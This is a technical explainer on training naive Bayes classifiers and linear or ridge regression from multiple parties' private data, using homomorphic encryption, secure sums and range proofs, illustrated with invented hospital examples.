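# Training naive Bayes and linear regression on private data held by several parties, using homomorphic encryption and range proofs

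## The problem: one model from records that cannot be pooled

Privacy-preserving data mining studies how several organisations can fit one statistical model to all their records while each keeps its own records private. It draws on statistics and on cryptography, where it is a special case of secure multiparty computation, in which participants with private inputs jointly compute an agreed function and learn only the result. Naive Bayes and linear regression suit this approach unusually well because they are simple models that depend on the data only through a modest set of sums. Naive Bayes is a classifier that judges how likely each category is from how often each feature value occurs in that category. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features.

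For example, three hospitals might each keep a table with the same columns: age, weight, test results, diagnosis, and the dose of a drug that turned out to suit the patient. Each table covers different patients. The hospitals want a classifier that suggests a diagnosis from the test results, and a formula that predicts the dose. They want to train both on all the patients' records, because the smallest hospital has too few patients to train either alone.

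Privacy policy and law can prevent several parties from copying their records into one table. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) gives hospitals as the classic example, since they may be forbidden ever to pool patient data or reveal it to each other. Where the law does allow pooling, it is slow. *Secure bioinformatics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route as a separate access agreement with each data owner, for a use fixed beforehand, before any file moves. Removing names and birth dates first does not solve the problem, because the remaining features often identify a person uniquely, especially when combined with public sources, as *Privacy-preserving dataset combination and Lasso regression for healthcare predictions* points out. A pooled database may also be shut down after public outcry, as happened in the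 late 1990s to one in which the Canadian government had joined citizens' records from several ministries (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009).

Statisticians call data like the hospitals' horizontally partitioned. Every party has the same columns but different rows, so one party holds all of each record. A party here is any organisation or person that holds some of the records and contributes sums computed from them. In vertically partitioned data the columns are split instead, as when a clinic holds people's blood pressure and a sequencing company holds the same people's genomes.

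### Why sums are enough

Suppose for a moment that the hospitals want only the average age of their patients (the figures are invented).

| Hospital | Patients | Sum of ages | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 11,000 | 55 |
| B | 500 | 31,000 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 2,100 | 42 |
| All three | 750 | 44,100 | 58.8 |

Averaging the three averages would give 53, which is wrong. Dividing the sum of the age totals by the sum of the patient counts gives 58.8, the same as a pooled table would. The count and the total are the sufficient statistics for this problem, meaning sums computed from the data that contain everything needed to get the answer.

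*Secure Statistical Analysis of Distributed Data* (2014), a white paper by the National Institute of Statistical Sciences for the US education statistics agency, generalizes this. With horizontally partitioned data, the parties can securely run any analysis whose sufficient statistics add up across their databases. Each statistic is a sum with one term per record, and the party that holds the record can compute its term alone. Each hospital can therefore sum its own terms, and adding the hospitals' sums gives the same total as pooling the records.

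For naive Bayes, the terms are zeros and ones, and the sums are counts of patients with a given diagnosis and a given test result. For linear regression, the terms are products of two entries in one patient's row, such as age times weight or age times dose. Their sums fill the Gram matrix (sums of products of pairs of features) and the cross-product vector (sums of each feature times the target value). If the records are split by columns, so that one party knows the ages and another the doses, neither can compute even one term of the age-times-dose sum alone.

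Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) proves that a ridge model computed from the parties' summed statistics equals the one computed from the pooled table, however unevenly the rows are divided among the parties. Most distributed training only approximates the pooled model.

The sums depend only on the data, so each party computes them once and one round of messages is enough. By contrast, in federated averaging, the standard way to train a model on scattered data, each participant adjusts the current model on its own records and sends the change to a server, which averages the changes and sends out a new model. According to Alsulaimawi, practical deployments need hundreds to thousands of such rounds. The repetition is necessary because the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the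 model, depends on the current model.

How much traffic this saves depends on the number of features, *d*, because each party sends *d*(*d*+1)/2 + *d* numbers. For ten features that is 65 numbers, and counting both directions, the single round uses less traffic than any repeated scheme of four or more rounds. For a thousand features it is 501,500, and the single round uses less traffic only if the repeated scheme needs at least 252 rounds. The hospitals' table has perhaps a dozen columns, so the single round saves traffic unless the repeated scheme would finish within a few rounds.

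An example from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences shows how parties can gain from a joint model. Its statisticians divided 1,318 chemical compounds among four imaginary drug companies and used regression to predict solubility in water. The regression had 91 coefficients, so one company, which received only 16 compounds, could not have fitted it alone. The larger companies gained too, because each lacked some chemical features and could learn about them only from the others' compounds.

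The parties must use the same units, and no patient may appear in two tables, because the sums would count that patient twice without warning. The parties must also agree in advance on what to compute. The white paper calls this requirement a "massive shortcoming" in many practical applications, since it rules out almost all of the browsing and plotting that analysts normally start with.

### Who takes part, and how they may misbehave

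If the hospitals sent their sums to a server, whoever ran it would see each hospital's figures. The systems described here therefore divide the work. *Drynx* (2019), by Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, describes a system for statistics and machine learning on distributed data in which the parties compute their local sums and encrypt them. Servers called computing nodes, each holding a share of the decryption key, add the ciphertexts (the encrypted numbers). The querier, the person who asked for the model, receives the total and computes the model from it. In the paper's hospital scenario, universities run the computing nodes for their researchers, and independent or governmental institutions run other servers that check the proofs and store the outcome. One machine may play several roles, so a hospital could also run a computing node. It would have good reason to, because the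 data stay confidential as long as at least one node does not collude with the rest.

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of misbehaving participant. A semi-honest participant follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, like a computing node that saves every message to study later. A malicious participant may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending garbage, stopping halfway or making up its data.

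The National Institute of Statistical Sciences considers semi-honesty a realistic assumption for government agencies that want a joint analysis, but its white paper also shows that a party can gain by cheating. Suppose every party receives the totals, and hospital B submits zeros instead of its true sums. B can add its true sums to the totals and compute the correct regression, while A and C unknowingly get a regression that omits B's patients. If B submits invented figures, A and C get a wrong model and will not notice unless the figures are absurd. Honest participation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a party can do better by deviating while the others stay honest.

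B's trick depends on seeing the totals. As a partial remedy, the white paper proposes a go-between with no data of its own, which computes the regression and returns only the coefficients. This makes it harder for B to undo the effect of its lie, but the go-between then knows more than any of the hospitals. The remedy also doesn't stop a party that wants to spoil the model and has no use for the correct one. Froelicher and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that the parties may be malicious.

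### Three cryptographic tools

With additively homomorphic encryption, combining two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the hidden numbers. A server can combine encryptions of 200 and 500 into an encryption of 700 without learning any of the three numbers. Some schemes also allow multiplication under encryption, but the hospitals don't need it because each does its multiplication on its own records before encrypting the results. Every encryption mixes in a fresh random number, so two encryptions of 200 look unrelated. Without this randomness, a server could work out a small count by encrypting 0, 1, 2 and so on, and comparing each result with the ciphertext it received. The parties encrypt under a collective key, a public key whose secret counterpart is split among the computing nodes, so all the nodes must take part in decryption.

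A commitment is a string that a party publishes to fix a number without revealing it. The party cannot later open the string to a different number, so commitments can ensure that a party uses the same number in different steps of a protocol. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan, Guo and Polychroniadou, 2025), a system for adding up data from many phones or laptops, each device encrypts its data in one step and feeds the encryption key into another, and a commitment ensures that both steps involve the same key. For the hospitals, the corresponding danger is that a party proves something about one number and contributes another.

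A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden value is true and reveals nothing else about the value. The kind that matters most here is the range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two public bounds. Hospital C could prove that its encrypted patient count lies between 0 and 100 without revealing that the count is 50. Current systems for secure addition use such proofs routinely. In *TAPAS* (2026), for instance, a participant can prove that no entry of its hidden vector exceeds a public limit in size, and that it masked the vector correctly.

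### Three questions to keep apart

These tools solve different problems, which are easy to confuse. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) distinguishes input privacy (who sees the inputs), input verification (whether anyone can rely on them) and output privacy (what the result reveals). In its comparison with a letter, the envelope provides input privacy, the signature provides input verification, and leaving out sensitive details provides output privacy.

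Encryption under a collective key deals with input privacy. Nobody outside hospital A sees its 11,000 unless all the computing nodes collude.

Encryption does not provide output privacy, because the result has to be revealed to someone. Lindell and Pinkas distinguish between how to compute a function without pooling the data and whether the function is safe to compute, and their methods address only the first. If hospital A learns the totals in the table above, it can subtract its own figures and find that the other two have 550 patients with a combined age of 33,100. If A and C share their figures, they can work out B's exactly. In *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis*, Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård (2026) ran this attack on simulated cancer data with between 2 and 100 sites. Whenever the exact totals were visible, a site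 recovered the combined counts of all the others without error, and with two sites those were the other site's own counts. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences says that its methods protect database owners from one another, but that as of 2014 nobody had studied whether they protect the people in the records. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* concludes that a complete system has to combine input privacy with a separate method for output privacy.

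Encryption makes it harder to verify inputs. An analyst with a pooled table would spot a patient aged 430, or a hospital that recorded weight in pounds. Encrypted sums cannot be inspected for such errors, and an implausible value can be encrypted as easily as any other. Once the computing nodes have added the hospitals' values together, even the person who reads the total cannot tell what each hospital contributed.

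The standard definition of security does not prevent participants from submitting false inputs. As Lindell and Pinkas explain, a protocol counts as secure if an attacker can do no more harm than in an ideal world where everyone gives their inputs to a fully trusted outsider, who does the computing. A participant in that ideal world can still submit a false input, so a protocol can be secure against malicious participants and still accept an invented sum. A signature shows who sent a number, but a hospital can sign a false one.

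Range proofs let the hospitals detect some of the bad inputs they would have found by inspecting each other's records. Suppose they agree that ages run from 0 to 120 and that B may contribute at most 500 patients. B's sum of ages must then lie between 0 and 60,000. If a clerk at B types 31,000,000 instead of 31,000, B cannot produce a valid proof, and the others can reject the contribution. But if B deliberately enters 21,000, as though its patients averaged 42 years instead of 62, the proof is still valid. The pooled average drops from 58.8 to about 45.5, and the other hospitals have no grounds for suspicion. Ma and colleagues say that malicious participants in their system can still affect the result, but only by misreporting their inputs within a range fixed beforehand.

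## Naive Bayes from encrypted counts

Training a naive Bayes classifier amounts to counting, and the classifier follows from the hospitals' total counts by a few divisions.

### From counts to probabilities

Suppose a patient has *J* features, with values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the classifier must choose among *K* classes (here, diagnoses). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class *k* given the features is proportional to P(*k*), the share of all patients in that class, times the probability of that exact combination of values within the class. The second factor is hard to estimate. Twelve tests with five possible results each have 244 million combinations, and almost none of them will ever turn up in the records. Naive Bayes therefore assumes that the features are independent within a class, so that the factor splits into a product:

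P(*k* | *x*) ∝ P(*k*) × P(*x*₁ | *k*) × P(*x*₂ | *k*) × … (one factor per feature)

The classifier picks the class with the largest product. Write *N* for the number of records, *N*(*k*) for the number in class *k*, and *N*(*k*, *j*, *v*) for the number in class *k* whose feature *j* has the value *v*. Then

P(*k*) = *N*(*k*) / *N* and P(*x*ⱼ = *v* | *k*) = *N*(*k*, *j*, *v*) / *N*(*k*).

If every feature has *V* possible values, each party encrypts a vector of *K* + *KJV* counts. With 20 diagnoses and the twelve tests above, that is 20 + 1,200 = 1,220 numbers, however many patients the hospital has. The vector is slightly longer than necessary, because the counts for the values of one feature must add up to the class count, but this redundancy is useful for catching errors.

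If no flu patient in the records had a certain test result, its estimated probability is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Additive smoothing avoids this by adding a constant *α*, often 1, to the count of each value, so the estimate becomes (*N*(*k*, *j*, *v*) + *α*) / (*N*(*k*) + *αV*). Since *α* and *V* are public, the querier can smooth the totals after decryption. The hospitals should not each add *α* to their own counts, because the total would then include it once per hospital.

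### The three hospitals' counts

Suppose that each hospital has 100 patients and that the only feature is whether the patient has a fever (the figures are invented).

| Hospital | Flu cases | Flu with fever | Other patients | Others with fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 70 | 14 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 80 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 41 | 50 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 200 | 30 |

The totals give P(flu) = 100/300, P(fever | flu) = 80/100 and P(fever | other) = 30/200. For a patient with a fever, the product is 0.333 × 0.8 = 0.267 for flu and 0.667 × 0.15 = 0.1 for other. Dividing 0.267 by the sum of the two products gives a 0.727 probability of flu, which equals the share of feverish patients who had flu (80/110). Smoothing the fever probabilities with *α* = 1 lowers it only to 0.721.

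The independence assumption has no effect when there is only one feature. But suppose the table also had a column for "temperature above 38 °C" that always agreed with the fever column. The assumption would then be false, and naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice and put the probability of flu at 0.934. The diagnosis would still be flu. This is partly why the classifier often works well even though its assumption is usually false, although its probabilities are less reliable than its classifications.

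The hospitals cannot divide before encrypting, just as they could not average their average ages. The mean of their separate estimates is 0.707, but the correct estimate, calculated from the totals, is 0.727. They cannot divide the encrypted totals either, because additively homomorphic encryption offers no way to divide one ciphertext by another. Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of hundreds of small numbers can become too small for a computer to represent. The hospitals cannot take these logarithms before encrypting, because the logarithm of a total is not the sum of their separate logarithms. Both operations are easy once the totals are decrypted.

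### Numeric features

For a numeric feature such as body temperature, naive Bayes usually assumes a normal distribution within each class, which requires only a mean and a variance. For every class, each hospital sends the number of patients *n*, the sum *S* of their values and the sum *Q* of the squared values. When *n*, *S* and *Q* are totalled over all hospitals, the mean is *S*/*n* and the variance is *Q*/*n* − (*S*/*n*)². With *K* classes and *J* numeric features, each hospital's vector has *K* + 2*KJ* entries.

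Suppose the 100 flu patients' temperatures sum to 3,850 and their squares to 148,321. The mean is 38.5 °C and the variance is 1,483.21 − 1,482.25 = 0.96. Subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers magnifies any rounding error, so it is better for the hospitals to agree on a public reference value, such as 37 °C, and sum the differences from it. The differences sum to 150 and their squares to 321, which give the same mean and variance. If the encryption scheme works only on whole numbers, the hospitals must also multiply decimals by an agreed factor before encrypting them.

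*PPDM-TAN* (Skarkala, Maragoudakis and colleagues, 2021) uses two passes instead. The parties first send counts and sums, and a data collector uses them to compute the mean. Each party then subtracts that mean from its own values and sends the sum of the squared differences. This avoids the rounding problem without a reference value, but it requires a second round of messages and reveals the class means to every party.

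### What to decrypt

The simplest choice is to decrypt the total counts. Whoever holds them can choose the smoothing later and add new patients without starting again. But each hospital can then subtract its own counts to learn the combined counts of the others, just as it could with the ages.

Decrypting only the probabilities, rather than the counts, hides little if the number of patients is known, and it requires a further protocol for dividing hidden numbers. With 300 patients, a flu probability of one third means 100 cases, and a fever probability of 0.8 among those cases means 80 patients with both flu and fever. It is therefore reasonable to treat the counts as part of the classifier.

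The most protective option is to decrypt only predictions. This keeps the model hidden, but the parties must run a joint computation for each new patient. Someone who can request enough predictions may still be able to reconstruct much of the model from them.

### Protocols from 2003 to 2009

Kantarcıoğlu and Vaidya's 2003 protocol for horizontally partitioned data, which long predates the term "federated learning", adds such counts privately with a secure sum, in which the parties pass a disguised running total around a ring. To add up the flu patients with fever, hospital A picks a random number, say 617, adds its own 24 and sends 641 to B. B adds 15 and sends 656 to C, which adds 41 and returns 697 to A. A subtracts 617 and announces the total, 80. The additions wrap around at a fixed large number, so the running total looks random to B and C.

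Everyone learns the total, and a party's two neighbours in the ring can work out its count by subtracting the number it received from the number it sent. With three hospitals this adds no risk, because any two can already find the third's count by subtracting their own from the total. With ten, two neighbours can expose the hospital between them even if the other seven are honest. Huai, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Naive Bayes Classification*, add that the messages are unencrypted, so an eavesdropper on both of a hospital's links can find its count the same way. Kantarcıoğlu and Vaidya later worked with Clifton to extend the work to cover vertically partitioned data as well, but according to Huai and colleagues the extended protocols do not resist collusion either.

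*Privacy-Preserving Classification of Customer Data without Loss of Accuracy* (Yang, Zhong and Wright, 2005) addresses the case where thousands of customers each hold only their own record and cannot pass messages around a ring. Instead, each customer sends one message to a data miner, the organisation that wants the classifier, and never communicates with another customer.

Every customer picks two secret numbers, *s* and *t*, and publishes *g*ˢ and *g*ᵗ, where *g* is a public number and the arithmetic makes it infeasible to recover the exponent from the power. Multiplying everyone's published values gives *g* to the power *S* and *g* to the power *T*, where *S* and *T* are the sums of all the secrets, which nobody knows. A customer whose answer is *d* (1 for "I had flu and a fever", otherwise 0) then computes and sends two values, *g* to the power *d* + *St* and *g* to the power *Ts*. The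 miner divides the first by the second for each customer and multiplies the results. Over all customers, the *St* terms and the *Ts* terms each add up to *ST*, so the masks cancel and only *g* to the power of the total remains. The miner finds the total by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on as the exponent.

With three customers the exponents might look like this.

| Customer | *d* | *s* | *t* | *d* + *St* − *Ts* |
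|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 + 45 − 24 = 22 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 + 9 − 36 = −27 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 + 54 − 48 = 7 |
| Sum | 2 | *S* = 9 | *T* = 12 | 2 |

The miner learns the total counts and can train the same classifier from them as from the unencrypted records. Yang and colleagues prove that the miner learns nothing more about honest customers, even if all but two of the customers collude with it. No protocol that reveals the total can tolerate more collusion, because all but one of the customers could subtract their own answers from the total to find the last one. A miner or customer who breaks the rules also gains no extra information, because customers only send messages and never respond to any.

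The proof assumes that the keys were distributed properly. If the miner can give a customer *g* raised to an exponent the miner chose, instead of *g* to the power *S*, the miner can compute that customer's mask and remove it. The published protocol protects only the features, and customers send their class labels openly. This would be unacceptable if the label were a diagnosis, but the hospitals could count the labels by the same masked method.

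The computation took little time even then. With ten features of eight values each and two classes, each customer made 160 encryptions in 120 milliseconds, and the miner needed 22 seconds for 10,000 customers on a 1 GHz computer. The keys were 512 bits long, which is too short to be secure today.

Magkos, Maragoudakis and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy in Privacy-Preserving Data Mining Using the Paradigm of Cryptographic Elections*, showed that one missing customer ruins the protocol's result. If customer 2 in the table loses the connection, the exponents sum to 29 instead of 2, and with realistic secrets the leftover mask is too large for the miner's search to finish. Customers also need new secrets for every count. If a customer reused them, dividing the new message by the old one would reveal whether the answer had changed.

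Yi and Zhang's 2009 protocol moves the work to two servers called semi-trusted mixers. Every party sends a message to each mixer, and the mixers run a two-party protocol and broadcast the classification result. The data stay private unless the two mixers collude, since together they hold everything the parties sent. The parties no longer have to trust their neighbours in a ring, but they all depend on the same two servers. A collective key extends this approach to any number of computing nodes.

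### From elections to range proofs

Magkos and colleagues noticed that counting patients with a fever resembles counting votes, and that cryptographers had already built more robust systems for elections. In the standard design, voters encrypt their votes under a key shared among several authorities, which decrypt only the sum. If someone doesn't vote, the authorities can still decrypt the sum of the other votes.

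Election schemes also have a way to pack several counts into one ciphertext. Each hospital multiplies its number of non-flu patients with fever by 1,000 and adds its number of flu patients with fever. A encrypts 14,024, B 8,015 and C 8,041. The sum is 30,080, from which anyone can read off the totals 30 and 80. This works as long as no total reaches 1,000.

Skarkala and colleagues apply the election model to a more elaborate classifier, in which each feature may also depend on one other feature. The parties encrypt their counts under the data collector's key, and the collector is supposed to combine counts from at least three parties before decrypting the result. Because the collector holds the whole key, it could instead decrypt a single hospital's message, which a collective key would prevent.

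Voters in these elections must also prove that their encrypted vote is valid, because otherwise one message could count as a thousand votes. Nothing in Yang and colleagues' protocol forces *d* to be 0 or 1, and they acknowledge that malicious customers may send invalid data. Magkos and colleagues argued that data mining could do without the proofs because its participants are usually assumed to be semi-honest. That is a weak reason to drop them, since a typing error does as much damage as a deliberately false value. Huai and colleagues allow for malicious parties and protect the honest ones' privacy with encryption and added noise, but they leave polluted data to future work.

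*Distributed and Secure ML with Self-tallying Multi-party Aggregation* (2018) combines hidden counts with range proofs for naive Bayes. Each user contributes a vector of class counts along with range proofs. For every feature, the user adds one vector per possible value and proves that these vectors sum to the class counts. For example, Hospital A would submit counts of 30 flu cases and 70 others, then 24 flu cases and 14 others with fever, then 6 flu cases and 56 others without fever. It would prove that 24 + 6 = 30 and 14 + 56 = 70 without revealing any of the numbers.

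The redundancy in the count vector helps catch false counts. If A entered 240 flu patients with fever instead of 24, it would need to enter −210 without fever to keep the sum correct. A range proof that every count is at least zero rules this out, so the hospitals need both kinds of proof. Together they guarantee that A's counts could have come from some real set of patients, but A can still choose which set. Drynx, which can verify encrypted frequency counts, would provide the totals for the same classifier.

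### Sharing weights instead of counts

*Federated Learning with Discriminative Naive Bayes Classifier* (Torrijos, Alfaro and colleagues, 2025) avoids sharing counts at all. It attaches a weight to each probability, so the score of a class becomes a weighted sum of log probabilities. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary naive Bayes. Training adjusts the weights to predict the class as well as possible, which can reduce the error caused by the independence assumption. In the example with the duplicate fever column, a weight of one half on each copy would bring the probability of flu back from 0.934 to 0.727.

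Each participant computes its probability tables from its own records and keeps them. The participants share only the weights, which they train by federated averaging, so a small hospital still relies on probabilities estimated from its few patients.

Torrijos and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets, divided among 5 to 100 participants. These are the test accuracies, in percent, of their best configuration, which limits each participant to five optimization steps per round.

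| Dataset | Records | 5 participants | 20 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Votes 84 | 435 | 94.9 | 95.2 | – |
| Soybean | 683 | 91.2 | 86.5 | 78.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 97.6 | 87.4 | 66.7 |
| Flare | 1,066 | 72.7 | 69.1 | 62.5 |
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 92.1 | 87.7 | 77.9 |
| Splice | 3,190 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 89.8 |
| Kr-vs-Kp | 3,196 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 93.8 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
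| Phishing Websites | 11,055 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Kr-vs-K | 28,056 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 27.6 |
| Connect-4 | 67,557 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 74.2 |

House Votes has too few records for 100 participants. On the other 11 datasets, mean accuracy fell from 86.1% with 5 participants to 77.6% with 100. The losses were worst where each participant had only a few records, as with tic-tac-toe. Ordinary naive Bayes trained on the summed counts is unaffected by the number of participants, because the totals are the same however the records are divided. With few participants it was generally less accurate than the weighted version, but with many it was more accurate.

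In a follow-up, *Federated Learning of AnDE Classifiers*, Torrijos, Alfaro and colleagues (2026) relaxed the independence assumption. An AnDE classifier (averaged *n*-dependence estimator) lets each feature depend on the class and on up to *n* other features, and averages over the possible choices of those features. Ordinary naive Bayes is the case *n* = 0. On the same 12 datasets, the weighted version with *n* = 2 had the highest mean accuracy for every number of participants. The gain was clear on Kr-vs-K, a chess endgame dataset in which each piece's position matters only in relation to the others, but negligible on small datasets such as Flare and Soybean.

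The comparison with shared counts in this second study is uneven because the participants that shared counts added random noise to them for a formal privacy guarantee, while those that shared weights added none. Models with a larger *n* use many more counts and so needed more noise, which contributed to a sharp drop in accuracy on Kr-vs-K with 20 or more participants. Encrypting the counts instead would have left the totals unchanged and provided input privacy, but not output privacy.

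Weights can reveal information about patients, although both papers base their privacy claim on the weights being "meaningless" because a weight of 0.7, unlike a count, does not describe any group of patients. A weight for a particular test result affects the training objective only through patients who have that result. If hospital C has no such patient, its weights for that result return to the server unchanged, and the server can infer that nobody at C had it. Neither paper proves a limit on such leaks or tests the method against an attack, and the first suggests adding differential privacy in future work.

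The hospitals could encrypt the weights too, since the server needs only their average, which is a sum divided by a public number. They would then have to repeat the encryption and joint decryption in every round, and the AnDE experiments used ten rounds. The counts need to be encrypted and jointly decrypted only once.

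## Linear regression from encrypted Gram matrices

Once the hospitals have their total counts, naive Bayes needs only a few divisions. Linear regression also starts from totals, but it then requires solving a system of equations. This is easy for anyone allowed to see the totals. Researchers have also found ways to solve the system while the totals stay hidden, but these require more computation.

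### From squared errors to sums

Suppose each patient has a vector *x* of *d* features and a target value *y*, such as a dose. One of the features is always 1, so that the formula can have an intercept. Linear regression predicts *y* as the weighted sum θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + …, written θᵀ*x* for short. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors, and ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights:

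*F*(θ) = Σ (*y* − θᵀ*x*)² + λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. At the minimum, the derivative of *F* with respect to each weight is zero, so −2 Σ *x*(*y* − θᵀ*x*) + 2λθ = 0. Rearranging gives

(*A* + λ*I*)θ = *b*, with *A* = Σ *xx*ᵀ and *b* = Σ *xy*.

Here *A* is the Gram matrix, *b* is the cross-product vector and *I* is the identity matrix. Party *i* writes its records as a table *X*ᵢ with one row per patient, and its targets as a vector *y*ᵢ, so its sums are *X*ᵢᵀ*X*ᵢ and *X*ᵢᵀ*y*ᵢ. Adding these over the parties gives *A* = Σ *X*ᵢᵀ*X*ᵢ and *b* = Σ *X*ᵢᵀ*y*ᵢ.

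Least squares has no unique solution if one feature duplicates another, because any split of the weight between the two gives the same predictions. Any λ above zero makes the solution unique. Since λ is public, whoever solves the system adds it once. Analysts usually leave the intercept out of the penalty.

The sum of age times weight equals the sum of weight times age, so *A* is symmetric and a party needs to send only *d*(*d*+1)/2 of its entries, plus the *d* entries of *b*. With 20 features and the constant, *d* is 21 and each party encrypts 231 + 21 = 252 numbers, regardless of how many patients it has. One of these numbers is the number of patients *n*, which is the sum of 1 × 1 over all records.

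Judging the model takes one more number, Σ*y*². The sum of squared errors is Σ*y*² − 2θᵀ*b* + θᵀ*A*θ, which can be computed without access to any record. Dividing this sum by Σ*y*² − (Σ*y*)²/*n* and subtracting the result from 1 gives *R*², the share of the variation in *y* that the model explains. For least squares, dividing the sum of squared errors by *n* − *d* estimates the variance of the errors. Multiplying that estimate by a diagonal entry of *A*⁻¹ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the corresponding weight.

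### Two hospitals by hand

In an invented example, the hospitals want to predict a patient's daily dose *y*, in milligrams, from *x* = (weight in kg − 50) / 10. Hospital A has three patients, who weigh 60, 70 and 90 kg and take 2, 5 and 9 mg. Hospital B has two, who weigh 80 and 100 kg and take 5 and 9 mg.

| Hospital | *n* | Σ*x* | Σ*x*² | Σ*y* | Σ*xy* | Σ*y*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 21 | 16 | 48 | 110 |
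| B | 2 | 8 | 34 | 14 | 60 | 106 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 55 | 30 | 108 | 216 |

With θ₁ as the intercept and θ₂ as the slope, the totals give two equations:

5θ₁ + 15θ₂ = 30
15θ₁ + 55θ₂ = 108

Subtracting three times the first equation from the second leaves 10θ₂ = 18, so the slope is 1.8 and the intercept is 0.6. From its own data alone, hospital A would have found a slope of 2.29 and hospital B a slope of 2, which are both too steep, as is their average.

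The sum of squared errors is 3.6 and *R*² is 1 − 3.6/36 = 0.9. The slope's standard error is 0.35. A ridge penalty of λ = 2 on the slope changes the 55 to 57, which lowers the slope to 1.5 and raises the intercept to 1.5.

### Encoding decimals as whole numbers

Many encryption schemes work only on whole numbers from 0 to *N* − 1, and larger values wrap around. The parties therefore use fixed-point encoding, multiplying every value by 2^*f* and rounding to the nearest whole number. With *f* = 8, the factor is 256, so 1.8 becomes 461 and 0.6 becomes 154.

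Multiplying two encoded numbers squares the scale, so the product has to be divided by 256² instead of 256. For example, 461 × 154 is 70,994, and dividing by 256² gives 1.083, close to the true product of 1.08. Every entry of *A* and *b* is a sum of such products, so they all carry the same factor of 2^(2*f*). This factor cancels in solving for θ only if λ carries it too and the constant feature is entered as 256 instead of 1.

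Each hospital multiplies its own records before encrypting, so it can avoid the doubled scale by computing its sums in ordinary decimal arithmetic and rounding each sum once, at scale 2^*f*. Multiplication under encryption unavoidably doubles the scale. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, describes a scheme for real numbers that handles this with a "rescaling" step after each multiplication. Addition leaves the scale unchanged, so sums over parties need no rescaling.

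The limit *N* must be large enough for the totals. If no feature or target exceeds *B* in absolute value, no entry of *A* or *b* exceeds *nB*², or *nB*² × 2^(2*f*) once encoded. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers, so *N* must be more than twice the encoded bound. For a million records with values between −1 and 1 and *f* = 20, *N* needs about 61 bits, with 20 for the number of records, 40 for the scale and 1 for the sign. If *N* is too small, the total wraps around without warning. With *N* = 1,000, for example, a total of 600 would come out as −400.

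The number of fractional bits the solver needs depends on the condition number of the matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. This ratio measures how much a small error in *A* or *b* can grow in θ. In experiments on artificial data, Nikolaenko, Weinsberg and colleagues needed 25 fractional bits for a relative error of about one in a million when the condition number was 10,000 (*Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression on Hundreds of Millions of Records*, 2013). The parties can lower the condition number by agreeing on reference values. In the example, it drops from 70 to 2 if both hospitals measure weight from 80 kg instead of 50 kg.

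### Decrypting the totals

The simplest method is to decrypt *A* and *b* and then solve the system. *Secure computation with horizontally partitioned data using adaptive regression splines* (Ghosh, Reiter and Karr, 2006) describes this method for statistical agencies that add their matrices entry by entry with a secure sum and share the totals, so that every agency can compute θ itself. With a collective key, only the querier has to receive the totals. Whoever receives them learns *A*, *b* and θ. According to Alsulaimawi, a server needs less than a second to solve the system for 1,000 features.

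Decrypted totals are also the most useful to an analyst. To test the model without a feature, the querier deletes the corresponding row and column of *A* and entry of *b*, then solves again. If the parties have also added up Σ*y*², the querier can compare all these smaller models without another round of messages.

Ghosh and colleagues use this to relax the requirement that the parties fix the model in advance. Each agency looks in its own data for knots, points where the slope of a feature's effect changes. The agencies share their knots, turn each into an extra column, add their enlarged matrices once, and then discard the columns that contribute little. On Los Angeles ozone data divided among three imaginary agencies, the method cut the squared error on 30 held-out days by 29% in one trial and 22% in another, compared with plain linear regression. Sharing a knot reveals a value from a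 real record, so an agency may prefer to share a nearby value.

The querier can also choose λ from the totals. Alsulaimawi's proposal to leave out one party at a time and test the resulting model on that party's records requires the server to have each party's separate matrix, which encryption is meant to hide. *FedPS* (2026) uses a Bayesian form of ridge regression that needs only the totals *A* and *b* and each trial model's total squared error. The server sends out every trial θ and adds up the parties' errors. The parties can avoid these extra rounds by sending Σ*y*² at the start, because the server can then compute the error from the totals.

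Narasimhan presents two packages for this method in the statistics language R. They add encrypted contributions from several sites under a key that no site holds alone. The packages assume semi-honest sites and do not detect false contributions.

### Encrypted matrix arithmetic

Hall, Fienberg and Nardi argued in *Secure Multiple Linear Regression Based on Homomorphic Encryption* (2011) that disclosing *A* gives away more than the parties need to fit the model, since the weights alone reveal less about the data than *A* does. They carried out the entire calculation on hidden numbers.

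The protocol splits every number into shares, which look random on their own but add up to the number modulo *N*. When the parties hold complete records, they start with *A* already split, because it is the sum of the hospitals' own matrices. Adding two shared numbers is easy because each party adds its own shares.

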